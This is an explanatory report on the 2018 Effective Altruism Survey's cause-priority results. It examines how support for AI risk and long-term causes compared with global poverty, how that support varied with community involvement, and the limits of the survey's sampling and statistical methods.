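# The 2018 EA Survey on Cause Selection: Support for AI Risk and the Long-Term Future

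## How the survey measured priorities and what the whole sample said

Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. Some give away part of their income, and others choose a career or do research with that aim. They disagree about which problems, or "causes", should get money and work. Four broad causes have long dominated the discussion: global poverty, animal welfare, the long-term future, and "meta" work, which means building up the movement and its supporting organisations. The long-term future cause includes existential risks, threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. Members call the last of these AI risk. Many supporters of work on AI risk hold longtermism, the view that effects on the long-run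 future are the most important consideration, or among the most important, in deciding how to do good.

The EA Survey is a recurring, voluntary online survey of people connected with effective altruism, open to anyone who finds the link. Two EA organisations, .impact and Charity Science, released a round in May 2014. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, presented the results as a supplement to anecdotes about the community. Further rounds followed in 2015, 2017 and 2018. By then .impact had become Rethink Charity, which ran the survey, and researchers at Rethink Priorities analysed the results.

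David Moss, Neil Dullaghan and Kim Cuddington wrote Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018: Cause Selection*. Moss (2019) posted it on the EA Forum, the movement's main online discussion site, on 18 January 2019 as part of the *EA Survey 2018 Series*. Global Poverty was the most popular single cause, but people more involved in the community leaned further towards AI risk and other long-term causes than the rest did. How reliable these findings are depends on who filled in the survey and on how the researchers worded and counted the answers.

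### Who answered

The survey team collected answers between 23 April and 25 May 2018, as Whetstone and Hurford describe in the *EA Survey 2018 Series* post on distribution and methodology. They spread the link through email lists, forums, social networks, personal contacts and messages to people who had taken earlier surveys. It drew 3,537 respondents, compared with 1,837 in 2017 and 2,904 in 2015. Tracking codes in the links showed how respondents reached the survey. The movement's official newsletter brought in 1,228 people, just over a third. The EA Forum brought in 441, links passed on by friends 426, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, 223. Only 22 came through the main link on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality with a long-standing interest in AI risk, though another 143 came from Slate Star Codex, a blog with an overlapping readership. Respondents' own accounts of how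 they heard of the survey did not perfectly match the tracking data.

The survey did not use a random sample. In the series' demographic report, Whetstone warns that the method favours people who subscribe to EA media, so the movement's real make-up probably differs from the sample's. Pollsters often correct such a skew by weighting. If a group responds at half the rate of everyone else, they count each of its answers twice. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, a later technical note on the survey, explains why weighting can't be used here.

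An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a movement has 2,000 forum members, of whom 40% respond, and 8,000 other members, of whom 20% respond. If 30% of the forum members and 15% of the others favour AI risk, the 2,400 responses put support at 20%. Weighting each forum member's answer by 2.5 and every other answer by 5 (the inverse of each response rate) gives the true figure of 18%. But calculating the response rates requires knowing how many people of each kind exist. If only 5% of the others had responded, the same 1,600 responses would represent 32,000 people, and the true figure would be just under 16%.

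Effective altruism has no membership roll. Rethink Priorities cites estimates of about 4,700 to 13,000 active members, and hundreds of thousands on the widest definition. Response rates can be estimated for only some groups. About 19% of the members of Giving What We Can, who pledge a share of their income to charity, appear in the 2018 data, while informal checks suggest response rates of around 40% among EA Forum members and members of local groups. These differences suggest that more active people are more likely to take the survey. Even with exact response rates, weighting the results would still rely on the assumption that the people in each group who didn't answer think like those who did.

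The researchers can check how much a result varies between recruitment channels. In the 2020 data, the share of men ranged from 59% among people who came through a shared link to 83% among those who had opted in through an earlier survey. Neither channel represents the whole movement, so this range is wider than the real uncertainty, but it shows how much recruitment can affect a result. The 2018 percentages therefore describe the people who answered, and whether they also describe "the community" became a separate dispute.

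The cause report covers only some of the 3,537 people who responded to the survey. Whetstone and Hurford removed 315 who did not indicate that they were effective altruists, and the team removed several hundred more when it cleaned the data. That left about 2,600 "identifiers", people who had heard of effective altruism, broadly subscribed to its ideas and accepted that the label could describe them, however loosely. Whetstone counts 2,607 of them and Moss and colleagues count 2,601, a difference too small to affect the results. The results are based on the 2,455 people (94% of the 2,601) who rated at least one cause.

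The test for whether someone identified as an effective altruist was loose. One commenter pointed out that someone who would never call themselves an effective altruist might still say yes to it. The test did exclude about 300 people who subscribed to the ideas but declined the label. Of these, 9% gave AI risk top priority, compared with 16% of identifiers. Because there were so few of them, adding them back would lower the AI figure by less than one percentage point.

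### The rating scale and the results

In 2014 respondents could only say yes or no to each cause. The survey team replaced this with a five-point scale in 2015 and has kept it since, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. For each cause in 2018, a respondent could choose one of these ratings:

- 5: it should be the top priority
- 4: it should be a near-top priority
- 3: it deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities
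- 2: it is not a priority, but should receive some resources
- 1: it should receive no resources

The survey also had an option for people who had not considered a cause or were not sure. An instruction to choose only one cause appeared beside the highest rating, but the form did not enforce it, and some people ignored it.

According to *Analysis Details*, an appendix to the cause report, the list had eleven entries: global poverty, AI risk, climate change, animal welfare, biosecurity, nuclear security, other existential risks, mental health, improving rationality and decision-making, cause prioritisation (research that compares causes) and meta charities. Biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks were new as separate entries. The 2015 and 2017 surveys had a single entry for all work on the far future other than AI.

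Global Poverty received more top-priority ratings than any other cause, as it had in previous years. It also had the largest share of respondents rating it top or near-top, at 65%. That share was between 31% and 48% for eight of the other ten causes, and 22% each for nuclear security and mental health. There was little outright opposition to any cause, and at least half of the respondents thought each one deserved significant resources or more.

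The median rating was 4 for Global Poverty and 3 for every other cause. Medians on a five-point scale show little about disagreement, since a cause that everyone finds moderately important can have the same median as one that splits people into enthusiasts and sceptics. But together with the 50% floor, these medians suggest that most respondents thought all the causes deserved some money, and that the sample was not divided into rival camps that wanted to defund each other's causes.

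AI risk came second in top-priority ratings and climate change third. In a companion analysis of 2,582 self-identified effective altruists, 16% gave top priority to AI risk and 13% to climate change. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018: Geographic Differences in EA* gives an overall share of 19.3% for AI risk but does not specify whom the percentage covers. Sixteen per cent of 2,582 is about 413 people, who would make up 19.3% of a group of roughly 2,140, so the higher figure may leave out respondents who gave no cause top priority, though this is a guess. Moss and colleagues show most of the other top-priority shares only as bars on a chart, so exact counts would have to come from the anonymised answers that Whetstone and Hurford released alongside the series.

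### One entry for poverty, four for the long-term future

Moss and colleagues call counting top-priority ratings the simplest way to read the data, "though crudest". Respondents mainly concerned about poverty had one obvious option, while those mainly concerned about the long-term future had four, so people with similar views could be divided among AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks. The same problem occurs in elections when a large bloc splits its vote among several candidates and can finish behind a smaller bloc.

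Adding the four shares together would address this. A commenter on the 2018 series did so and got 28% for catastrophic risks, 27% for global poverty, 27% for meta work, 13% for climate change, 10% for animal welfare and 4% for mental health. On this count, the long-term causes are level with global poverty or slightly ahead. Including climate change among them raises their share to 41%, which puts them clearly in the lead.

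Those six figures add up to 109%, however, because 403 people, about 16% of respondents, rated more than one cause as the top priority in 2018. Someone who gave that rating to both AI risk and biosecurity is counted twice in the combined total, whereas someone who gave it to both Global Poverty and animal welfare is counted only once in each, because the survey never subdivided those causes. Adding the figures therefore inflates the category with the most entries.

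Moss and colleagues combined the four causes differently, counting each person once if they had given top priority to at least one of them. The gap between Global Poverty and the long-term future shrank substantially, but Global Poverty stayed ahead. When the team looked for traits that predicted a person's top cause, they left out all 403 people with several top priorities. *Analysis Details* reports that the headline results were the same with or without them.

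Vote-splitting between AI risk and other far-future work cannot explain poverty's lead in 2017. That year 601 people, nearly 41% of respondents, gave top priority to poverty, 237 to AI risk and 150 to other far-future work. Some people may have chosen both of the last two, so the number who chose at least one was between 237 and 387. Even the upper limit is more than 200 below the count for poverty.

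Readers first drew a different conclusion because the team had mistakenly published a chart of near-top ratings under the heading of top ratings. From that chart, one commenter counted about 800 people for the two long-term causes and 600 for poverty. She argued that most effective altruists put the long-run future first and that the team's choice of categories had obscured this. After the correct numbers appeared, she accepted the emphasis on poverty. But her point about categories does not depend on the faulty chart. "Poverty" already combines health, education and economic programmes, and splitting those apart while keeping the long-term future as one category would tilt the result toward the long-term future.

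One commenter objected that the list of causes mixed ends with means, because poverty, animal welfare and AI are things a person might want to change, while politics and rationality are ways of changing them. He proposed asking about ends and means separately, and also asking whether respondents cared about creating additional happy people or only about making existing people happy. He reasoned that someone might value the far future enormously but still work on poverty because they doubt anyone can do much about existential risk. Cause ratings don't distinguish this person from someone who puts no special weight on the future.

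Commenters also disagreed about the category's name. In 2017 it was "far future", and one commenter asked for "long-term future" instead, because the older phrase made the view sound stranger than it was and suggested indifference to everything that happens before then. Another thought the proposed name was worse, arguing that factory-farm reform, medical progress and environmental protection all affect the long term, so reserving the phrase for existential risk was a branding tactic. A defender of the change replied that "existential risk" means nothing to newcomers and that even insiders misuse it to mean only extinction. "Global catastrophic risk" had some support as a compromise.

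The choice of label affects who belongs in the group. Moss and colleagues thought it fairly uncontroversial to include their four causes in the category, but conceded that its boundaries were unclear. A respondent might choose climate change, animal welfare or better decision-making because of its long-run effects. Some long-run concerns, such as widening the circle of beings that people care about, would not fit what most effective altruists meant by the category. Moss and colleagues said they were considering a direct question about the long-term future for later surveys.

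### A different question in 2019

In the next year's survey, reported in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, respondents rated the detailed causes as before, then answered a new question that required them to pick exactly one of five broad areas: Global Poverty, Animal Welfare, Meta, Long Term Future / Catastrophic and Existential Risk Reduction, or Other. Of the 2,513 respondents who identified as effective altruists, 2,024 answered it. The long-term future came first with 40.8%, and Global Poverty second with about 32%.

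But Global Poverty was still ahead on the detailed list, which largely the same people had just filled in. It received 476 top-priority ratings, which made up 22% of all such ratings and came from 28% of the 1,687 people who gave at least one. Merging the four long-term causes and counting each person once, as in 2018, still left the long-term future in second place, so the order of the two depended on the question. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a digest of a later round, reports that AI risk has since narrowly overtaken Global Poverty.

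Rethink Priorities compared the two sets of answers to see which broad area the supporters of each detailed cause chose when they could pick only one. The table gives each group's most common choice.

| Detailed cause rated top priority | Most common broad choice | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Global Poverty | Global Poverty | 87% |
| AI risk | Long-term future | 85% |
| Animal welfare | Animal Welfare | 80% |
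| Other existential risks | Long-term future | 77% |
| Nuclear security | Long-term future | 60% |
| Meta | Meta | 60% |
| Biosecurity | Long-term future | 55% |
| Climate change | Long-term future | 46% |
| Mental health | Global Poverty | 37% |
| Cause prioritisation | Meta (long-term future close behind, at 35%) | 36% |
| Rationality and decision-making | Long-term future | 33% |

*Respondents with several top priorities, 278 people in 2019, appear in more than one row.*

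Supporters of AI risk mostly chose the long-term future, as the 2018 grouping assumed they would. Surprisingly, only a little over half of biosecurity's supporters did, although Moss and colleagues had counted it wholly as a long-term cause. Support from people outside the four causes made up for such losses, including about a third of those who favoured cause prioritisation or better decision-making. Some support for the long-term future may also have come from the at least 337 respondents who answered the forced-choice question without having given any detailed cause the highest rating.

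Climate change was the second most popular detailed cause in 2019, so the 46% of its supporters who chose "long term future" were a sizeable group, and their answers are the hardest to interpret. They may have been longtermists whom the 2018 method had missed, but one of the survey's researchers doubted this in a later exchange on the Forum. Someone who wants the world to be habitable in a hundred years may choose "long term future" without accepting the longtermist case for working on AI or pandemics, and the other options were a poor fit for climate supporters. The researcher also noted that people who favoured climate change tended to be newer to the movement and less involved in it than those who favoured AI risk. If he is right, the 40.8% overstates support for longtermism as the movement understands it, but by an unknown amount, because nobody asked respondents why they chose as they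 did.

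## How priorities differed between more and less involved respondents

The research team inferred how involved people were in effective altruism from other answers, mainly the groups they belonged to, because the 2018 survey did not ask about involvement directly. Each indirect measure picks out a somewhat different set of people.

### Stand-ins for involvement

The team looked first at members of the EA Forum, who numbered 523, or 20% of the respondents who identified as effective altruists. Discussion on the Forum is often long and technical, and Rethink Priorities reasoned in a companion analysis that members were especially likely to know the movement's arguments in depth. Looking at Forum members leaves out people who give or work a great deal for EA causes but aren't interested in online debate. It also includes some people who had joined but were no longer active, since the Forum had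 only about 500 active members at the time and they can't all have taken the survey.

Membership in the main EA Facebook group is a much looser test of involvement. Just over half of the sample belonged to the group, and only about 57% of its more than 16,000 members were active. Membership separates people with some tie to the community from people with none, but it doesn't show how strong that tie is.

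Support for AI risk among LessWrong members is harder to interpret. Of about 550 respondents who were members, only 165 also belonged to the EA Forum. Given LessWrong's focus, many members may have cared about AI risk before they heard of effective altruism, so their support for it may have nothing to do with involvement in the movement. When the team sorted respondents into seven clusters by their group memberships, AI risk was the most common top cause in three. One consisted mainly of LessWrong members who took little part in EA groups, and the other two, together about 18% of the sample, consisted of people active across several groups. Global Poverty led in the other four clusters. Two of those four, together about 35% of the sample, consisted largely of people who belonged to the Facebook group and a local group but to neither forum, which suggests that a social tie to the movement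 did not by itself go with a preference for AI risk.

Two further measures of involvement are coaching from 80,000 Hours and having changed career because of effective altruism. About a third of respondents (33.9%) reported such a change, and slightly more expected to make one. These measures reflect what people do as well as what they say, but they miss people who are settled in a job or retired. They may also favour some causes, because people can donate to poverty charities while staying in an ordinary job but may have to leave it to do research on AI risk.

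Rethink Priorities also examined people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge and had changed career or expected to. They made up 22.9% of the sample, slightly more than Forum members did, but only 38% of them belonged to the Forum, so these measures of involvement overlap little. "More involved" can therefore mean more immersed in EA discussion or more committed in money and work, and the 2018 findings mostly concern immersion in discussion.

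### What simple comparisons showed

Forum members gave top priority to AI risk, cause prioritisation and meta charities more often than non-members, and to Global Poverty and climate change less often. The contrast was most striking for climate change, which came third in the whole sample but was among the least popular choices among Forum members. Members of the Facebook group differed from non-members in the same directions, even though the group has much less advanced content. LessWrong members supported AI risk substantially more than other respondents, as expected from the site's history.

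The average ratings on the five-point scale followed the same order. People who belonged to neither forum gave Global Poverty its highest average rating and AI risk its lowest, while those who belonged to both did the opposite.

Men were more likely than women to choose AI risk as their top priority (22.6% compared with 9.3%) and less likely to choose climate change (7.9% compared with 15.7%). Global Poverty was the most common choice for both. Differences by diet were even larger for animal welfare, which 76.9% of vegans rated as a top or near-top priority, compared with 43.7% of vegetarians and 19% of people who ate meat.

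These traits are correlated. Women made up a smaller share of almost every EA group than of the whole sample, so comparing Forum members with non-members partly means comparing men with women. The team used three statistical methods to try to separate these influences.

### Three ways of separating the influences

The first, multinomial regression, deals with a choice among several options that have no natural order. The team took each respondent's single top cause as the outcome, which is why it left out the 403 people with several. The predictors included group membership, gender, age, diet, 80,000 Hours coaching and the route by which people had become involved. Global Poverty served as the base, which means that the model has one equation for each other cause, comparing it with poverty. For AI risk the equation has this form:

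ln [P(AI risk) / P(Global Poverty)] = a + b₁ × (Forum member) + b₂ × (woman) + …

Coefficients on this scale are hard to interpret, so the team converted them into average marginal effects. For a yes-or-no trait such as Forum membership, this means predicting each respondent's probability of choosing AI risk twice, once as a member and once as a non-member, with all else unchanged. The effect is the average difference between the two predictions. The team highlighted statistically significant effects of at least ten percentage points.

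In this analysis, LessWrong members were more likely to choose AI risk and less likely to choose climate change or animal welfare. EA Forum members were more likely to choose AI risk and less likely to choose Global Poverty, and the effect was larger for people who belonged to both forums. Women remained less likely than men to choose AI risk when the analysis adjusted for group membership and the other predictors.

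Priorities also varied with how people became involved in effective altruism. Those who came through Giving What We Can were more likely to choose Global Poverty and less likely to choose AI risk, while those who came through 80,000 Hours or a personal contact showed the opposite pattern. However, how people joined was related to when they joined. According to Rethink Priorities, Giving What We Can introduced no more than 5% of each year's newcomers after 2012, while the share who first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours rose from 9% in 2016 to 25% in 2018. Yet recent arrival is a poor explanation for why people who came through 80,000 Hours favoured AI risk, because newcomers in general were less likely to belong to either forum and slightly more likely to favour climate change.

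The second method, ordinal regression, uses ratings of every cause on the full five-point scale and keeps respondents with several top priorities, whereas a regression on top causes uses only the top choice. A separate model for each cause estimates how strongly each trait is associated with higher or lower ratings. Members of the Forum, the Facebook group or LessWrong again tended to rate AI risk higher and Global Poverty, climate change or both lower, as did people who had changed career because of effective altruism. People who had come through Giving What We Can rated poverty and climate change higher. Those who had come through 80,000 Hours rated poverty lower and AI risk, cause prioritisation and other long-term causes higher. The year someone first heard of effective altruism made little difference after controlling for the other traits.

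The third method, multiple correspondence analysis, is descriptive rather than predictive. It turns each possible answer into a column of zeros and ones, then finds the few axes along which respondents differ most. On the resulting map, answers that the same people tend to give lie close together. Nenadić and Greenacre set out the steps in *Computation of Multiple Correspondence Analysis, with code in R*.

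The analysis included group memberships, routes into the movement, gender, diet, politics and career coaching. The first axis mainly separated people who took part in the Facebook group, local groups and the Forum from those who did not. On the second axis, LessWrong members and people who had become more involved through Slate Star Codex were towards one end. Women, people on the political left, and those who had joined through The Life You Can Save, a charity that historically focused on global poverty, were towards the other.

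The team marked each person's cause ratings on the map only after building it. High ratings for Global Poverty and climate change were associated with the less involved end of the first axis, and high ratings for AI risk and other existential risks with the more involved end. LessWrong membership mainly shaped the second axis, which is some evidence that LessWrong's influence doesn't fully explain the link between involvement and AI risk. But this evidence comes from interpreting a map, which gives no estimate of how much of the link would remain without LessWrong members.

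### How strong the link was

The regression on top causes had a pseudo R² of 0.17, which does not mean that it explained 17% of the variance. An ordinary linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, and R² is the share of the variation in that number that the predictions account for. A person's top cause is not a number, so statisticians use various substitutes on a similar scale, which can differ widely for the same model. UCLA's *FAQ* on the subject applies several of them to one model of 200 observations and gets values from 0.27 to 0.52.

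The most popular version, McFadden's, is

pseudo R² = 1 − ln L(full model) / ln L(model without predictors)

where L, the likelihood, is the probability that a model assigns to all the answers people actually gave. The model without predictors treats everyone alike and uses only the overall popularity of each cause. Veall and Zimmermann (1996), in *Pseudo-R2 Measures for Some Common Limited Dependent Variable Models*, describe the measure as the gain in log-likelihood from the predictors, relative to the largest gain possible.

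If the team's 0.17 is McFadden's measure, and the model without predictors gives a typical respondent's actual choice a probability of 14%, the full model would raise this to about 20% (0.14 to the power of 0.83). That is a real improvement, but the person's choice would still be hard to predict. The 0.17 may still look worse than it should to readers used to linear regression. Veall and Zimmermann discuss typical cases in which McFadden's measure is about 0.25 while another measure, closer to the ordinary R², is about 0.5.

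The two axes of the correspondence analysis captured about 13% of the variance in respondents' memberships, diet, politics and other characteristics. According to *Analysis Details*, the team did not use cause preferences to construct the axes, so this figure does not mean that involvement explains 13% of people's priorities. Raw percentages also tend to be low with this method because the standard calculation includes each question's cross-tabulation with itself. In an example from Nenadić and Greenacre with four questions about attitudes to science, two axes account for 22% of the variation before correcting for this and 79% after.

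Group differences can be real even if they predict individual answers poorly. Men put AI risk first almost two and a half times as often as women did, but guessing "AI risk" for every man would be wrong more than three times in four. Global Poverty is the best single guess for both men and women, so knowing a respondent's gender would not change the guess. Large samples can also reveal quite small differences. With 523 Forum members and about 2,080 others, a gap of four percentage points on a cause with around 20% support would be statistically significant if these were random samples. *Inference and Prediction Diverge in Biomedicine* (2020) examines a similar tension in medicine between methods for detecting differences between groups and methods for predicting what will happen to one person.

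Two other problems are better reasons for caution than the low pseudo R². Except for the largest effects, the confidence intervals for the general trend across the two forums included zero, so the data were compatible with no difference. The ordinal models also assume "proportional odds", meaning that a trait multiplies the odds of reaching each step of the scale by the same factor. For instance, LessWrong membership would have to raise the odds of rating AI risk at least 3 by the same factor as the odds of rating it 5. *Analysis Details* reports that some predictors violated this assumption for all eleven causes (it attributes the problem to the multinomial model, presumably by mistake, since that model doesn't make the assumption). Models that relaxed the assumption fitted little better, so the team relied more on the simple comparisons.

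The team had also used those simple comparisons to choose its predictors. After seeing the results, it suggested that people might move towards AI risk as they take a larger part in online discussion, but warned that this interpretation was tentative. Because the idea came from these data, they can't be used to test it independently.

### The 2019 replication

Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* came closer to such a test. Based on the 2018 results, the researchers expected LessWrong and Forum members to rate AI risk higher, and Global Poverty and climate change lower, than non-members did, and the 2019 results matched. The two samples probably share many people, since the survey team recruits partly by writing to earlier respondents, so this is weaker confirmation than an entirely new sample would give.

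The models mostly repeated the 2018 ones and predicted no better. Rethink Charity estimated that the ordinal models explained 2–11% of the variance, and that a multinomial model of the new question, which required respondents to choose one broad area, explained about 15%. The table lists the largest associations in the ordinal models.

| Trait | Direction | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
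| Vegetarian or vegan | Animal welfare higher | 7 (5.5–9) |
| Not on the left or centre-left | Climate change lower | 2.8 (2.1–3.8) |
| LessWrong member | AI risk higher | 2.5 (1.8–3.4) |
| Joined through The Life You Can Save | Global Poverty higher | 2.3 (1.6–3.4) |
| LessWrong member | Global Poverty lower | 2 (1.5–2.8) |
| EA Forum member | Global Poverty lower | 2 (1.5–2.7) |
| Joined through 80,000 Hours | AI risk higher | 1.9 (1.5–2.4) |
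| Male | Climate change lower | 1.9 (1.5–2.4) |

If 15% of otherwise similar non-members put AI risk top, an odds ratio of 2.5 implies that about 31% of LessWrong members would, with a range of 24% to 38% across the interval. In that example, members are about twice as likely to put AI risk top, not two and a half times. The difference is large, but much smaller than the one diet makes to views on animal welfare. The table includes Forum membership only for its link with lower ratings of poverty. Its link with AI risk was not among the strongest once the model accounted for LessWrong membership and the other traits.

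On the broad question, LessWrong members were 19.8 percentage points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future (interval 13–27), and people with 80,000 Hours coaching were 15 points more likely (7–23). People who joined through Giving What We Can were again more likely to choose Global Poverty, by 10 points (5–15).

Rethink Charity thought the ordinal estimates were probably too high. The proportional-odds assumption was again doubtful, and this time the researchers could not identify which predictors violated it. Many predictors also overlapped, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. In 2018, for example, 83% of Forum members also belonged to the Facebook group.

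In the 2019 survey, people also rated their own engagement on a five-step scale, from having only heard of effective altruism to helping lead a group or working at an EA organisation. This measure does not depend on membership of any particular forum. Highly engaged people gave long-term causes higher average ratings than less engaged people did. However, those who reported no engagement favoured the long-term future on the broad question more than the mildly or moderately engaged did, although they gave AI risk some of its lowest ratings.

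The researchers repeated the correspondence analysis on 1,307 people, after removing a category of "other" groups because a handful of members of an EA memes group had overwhelmingly influenced the results. People who were more active in the community again tended to rate AI risk more highly, and this held when the researchers used self-rated engagement instead of the measures of activity. Active members also rated animal welfare more highly than less active members did, so the causes they favoured extended beyond the long-term future.

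## Whether support for AI risk rose, and why

Moss and colleagues compared groups of people within a single year, so a gap between Forum members and other respondents in 2018 does not mean that anyone had changed their mind. For earlier years, they offered only the 2017 chart, as "a rough comparison". When a commenter on the *EA Survey 2018 Series* asked for year-on-year percentage changes, the researchers advised against calculating them because different people may have taken the survey each year and the list of causes had changed.

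About 16% of respondents gave AI risk top priority in both 2017 and 2018, so the calculation would not show a rise anyway. The evidence for a rise comes from other reports in the series, which are based on tracking the same people over time, asking respondents what they used to think, or comparing average ratings over many years.

### The same people, two years apart

Hurford and Barnett (2017) used the email addresses that respondents can choose to leave to match 184 people who had answered the survey in both 2015 and 2017. For each cause, they calculated the net shift, which is the number of people who moved it into the top two ratings minus the number who moved it out. They also reported movements into and out of the highest rating alone. The table converts their percentages into numbers of people.

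| Cause and ratings counted | Moved up | Moved down | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk, top or near-top | 36 | 7 | +29 |
| AI risk, top only | 24 | 13 | +11 |
| Global Poverty, top or near-top | 9 | 17 | −8 |
| Global Poverty, top only | 11 | 35 | −24 |

On the broader count, the rise for AI risk is clear, but the fall for poverty is not. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split as uneven as AI risk's 36 to 7 would almost never happen by chance, while one as uneven as poverty's 17 to 9 would happen about one time in six. For the highest rating alone, poverty's loss is far too large to be chance, but the change for AI risk is unclear, because a split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten.

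At least 18 of the 35 people who stopped rating poverty as the top priority must still have rated it near-top, because only 17 people dropped it from the top two ratings, so many of these changes were modest. AI risk moved up to join poverty among the leading causes. Far-future causes other than AI also gained (+14), and politics lost more than any other cause (−13).

Attrition is a serious weakness of the panel. According to Rethink Priorities, only 16% of the 2015 respondents who identified as effective altruists and gave an email address appeared under the same address in 2017. If the 184 are that 16%, about 970 others disappeared from the data. Some had probably changed their address, and others had lost interest in the survey or the movement. A net move of 3% away from AI risk among the missing would cancel out the gain among the 184. There is no particular reason to think they moved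 that way, but the panel can't rule it out.

In the 2017 report on causes, McCormick also found that the share of respondents who wanted no resources to go to AI had dropped from about 16% in the earlier surveys to about 6%. She took this as support for the common belief that the movement had become more accepting of the cause. But these were different samples, and the share would also have fallen if opponents had left or if newcomers had been friendlier to AI work from the start.

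Hurford and Barnett also compared "veterans", who had heard of effective altruism by 2013, with people who had heard of it later. They had in mind a popular story in the movement, that poverty attracts newcomers, who come to favour AI risk after longer exposure. The 2017 data fitted the story. About half of the veterans rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, compared with a smaller share of newcomers. Veterans were also less keen on poverty, though most still rated it highly. The differences remained when the researchers used any other year from 2011 to 2015 as the cutoff.

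However, veterans may have differed from later recruits from the start, or those who favoured poverty as a cause may have left. Hurford and Barnett found that in 2015 newcomers supported poverty less than veterans did, which counts against the idea that veterans had always supported it less. By 2017 the pattern had reversed, but this could have come from a new wave of recruits who favoured poverty as easily as from veterans changing their minds, and Hurford and Barnett conceded that the data were not entirely clear. Joining date also mattered little in the 2018 regressions.

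### Three explanations for the gap

Another commenter on the 2018 cause report asked whether involvement made people favour AI risk as a cause, or whether people who already favoured it got more involved. Moss replied that several mechanisms were probably operating at once and might reinforce one another.

People might change their views as they spend time in the movement and encounter its arguments. Moss found this quite plausible because there were known cases of people changing their views, and most seemed to move towards long-term causes. Supporters of other causes might also leave in greater numbers. Moss wrote that long-term causes had more official and unofficial approval, and that people often treated support for other causes as a sign of not really understanding effective altruism. He knew many people who talked about leaving for this reason, but none who had done so. Alternatively,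 a third factor might draw people both to the movement and to AI risk. Moss said that without data on the same individuals over time, nobody could tell how much people were changing their views and how much the membership of the groups was changing.

The 2015–2017 panel is a small set of such data. Departures can't explain its results, because all 184 people stayed long enough to answer twice. A fixed trait, such as having arrived through LessWrong, can't by itself explain why the same person rates AI risk higher two years later. So at least some people changed their views, but it is much less clear that involvement was the reason. Concern about AI may also have been growing outside the movement during those two years, which could have influenced everyone in the panel, and the net shifts do not separate more involved people from less involved ones.

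A third factor, such as temperament, which the 2018 regressions could not adjust for, could still account for much of the gap at any one time. In *EA Survey*, a report on the 2022 round, Elsey (2024) describes four attitudes that tended to go together: accepting interventions with a low chance of a very large effect, being roughly neutral about risk, putting the long-term future first, and expecting most future value to lie in digital minds. People's average agreement with these ideas correlated at 0.55 with how far they favoured long-term causes over near-term ones, accounting for about 30% of the variance. More engaged people also agreed more with all four.

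People who are comfortable with long shots may therefore be more likely both to become engaged and to favour AI risk. But people may also learn that attitude from the movement, in which case it is part of how involvement changes their views. Some of the correlation is also close to circular, because putting the long-term future first is nearly the same as favouring long-term causes.

### What people remembered in 2019

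In 2019 the survey team asked respondents whether their top cause had changed since they first got involved. Of the 1,944 people who answered, 42% said that it had. According to Rethink Priorities, 57% of those who described their original cause had started with Global Poverty and 11% with climate change. The team did not ask directly which cause people had switched to, so it inferred this from their other answers. About 54% of those who had changed chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad area. On the detailed list, AI risk was the most common new priority among people who had started with poverty or animal welfare, but most of them had switched to other causes.

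These answers suggest a net movement towards long-term causes. Of the respondents who described their original cause, 68% had started with poverty or climate change, so at most 32% had started with AI risk or another long-term cause, but 54% ended up with one. Among all respondents who chose the long-term future, 55% had changed cause since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose Global Poverty.

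People who started with Global Poverty were only somewhat more likely to switch than people who started with other causes. The 57% figure is high mostly because so many people started with poverty. About 32% of respondents chose Global Poverty as their broad area, and 84% of these had never changed. Adding those who had switched away from it implies that roughly 970 of the 1,944 respondents started there and that about 46% of them switched away, compared with a little under 40% of people who started with other causes. These figures are rough because slightly different groups answered each question. The more distinctive finding is that so many switchers ended up in the same broad area.

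Highly engaged respondents had nearly twice the odds of having changed cause. This fits the idea that involvement changes people's minds, but changing cause could also lead to more involvement. Someone who comes to favour AI risk may then take a job at an EA organisation, which counts as high engagement on the survey's scale. The answers also rely on memory, and some people may have started with poverty only because they had not yet heard of the alternatives.

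### People who left

All of these findings come from people who were still in the movement when surveyed. In a hypothetical movement of 100 members, 60 prioritise poverty, 20 AI risk and 20 something else. If half of the poverty supporters leave and nobody changes their mind, support for AI risk rises from 20% to 29%, and support for poverty falls from 60% to 43%. A survey of only the remaining 70 people could not show whether these shares changed because people left or because they changed their minds.

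People leave effective altruism often enough for Moss's second explanation to matter. Rethink Priorities compared the number of people who took earlier surveys with the number who said in 2018 that they had joined by the time of those surveys, and estimated that about 60% of members remain after four or five years. Giving What We Can's figures from 2014 imply that about 74% of its members remain after five years. Neither estimate shows whether supporters of some causes leave faster than supporters of others, which we would need to know to test the explanation.

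The 2018 survey offers an indirect clue in respondents' ratings of how welcoming they found the movement. Rethink Priorities reports that those who put AI risk or meta charities first found it more welcoming than those who put Global Poverty first. Time in the movement does not explain this difference, because newer members generally gave higher ratings, while supporters of AI risk tended to be long-standing members.

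The difference was small, however. The models explained only 2–3% of the variation in ratings, and only 6% of all respondents found the movement unwelcoming. The researchers at first extended the finding to long-term causes in general but withdrew that claim after a reader criticized it. Feeling less welcome might give poverty supporters a reason to leave, but the ratings do not show that they left. People who had already left because they felt unwelcome were also unlikely to be in the sample.

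Evidence from 2019 is mixed. Interest in effective altruism had grown over the previous year for 43% of respondents and declined for 18%. Among those who explained a decline, about 18% said they had become too busy and 12% mentioned cause preferences, often complaining that one cause had come to dominate. But the researchers found no cause whose supporters were especially likely to be losing interest. People who rated any given cause highly were about as likely as others, or more likely, to report growing interest.

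*Retention in EA Part I Survey Data* includes interviews with people about why others who were highly engaged had left. One interviewee mentioned disagreement over causes, four mentioned interpersonal conflict, and five mentioned cultural fit. If this is typical, disagreement over causes is a minor reason for highly engaged people to leave. But the sample is tiny, the answers are secondhand, and someone whose priorities differ from those around them might well describe the problem as one of cultural fit.

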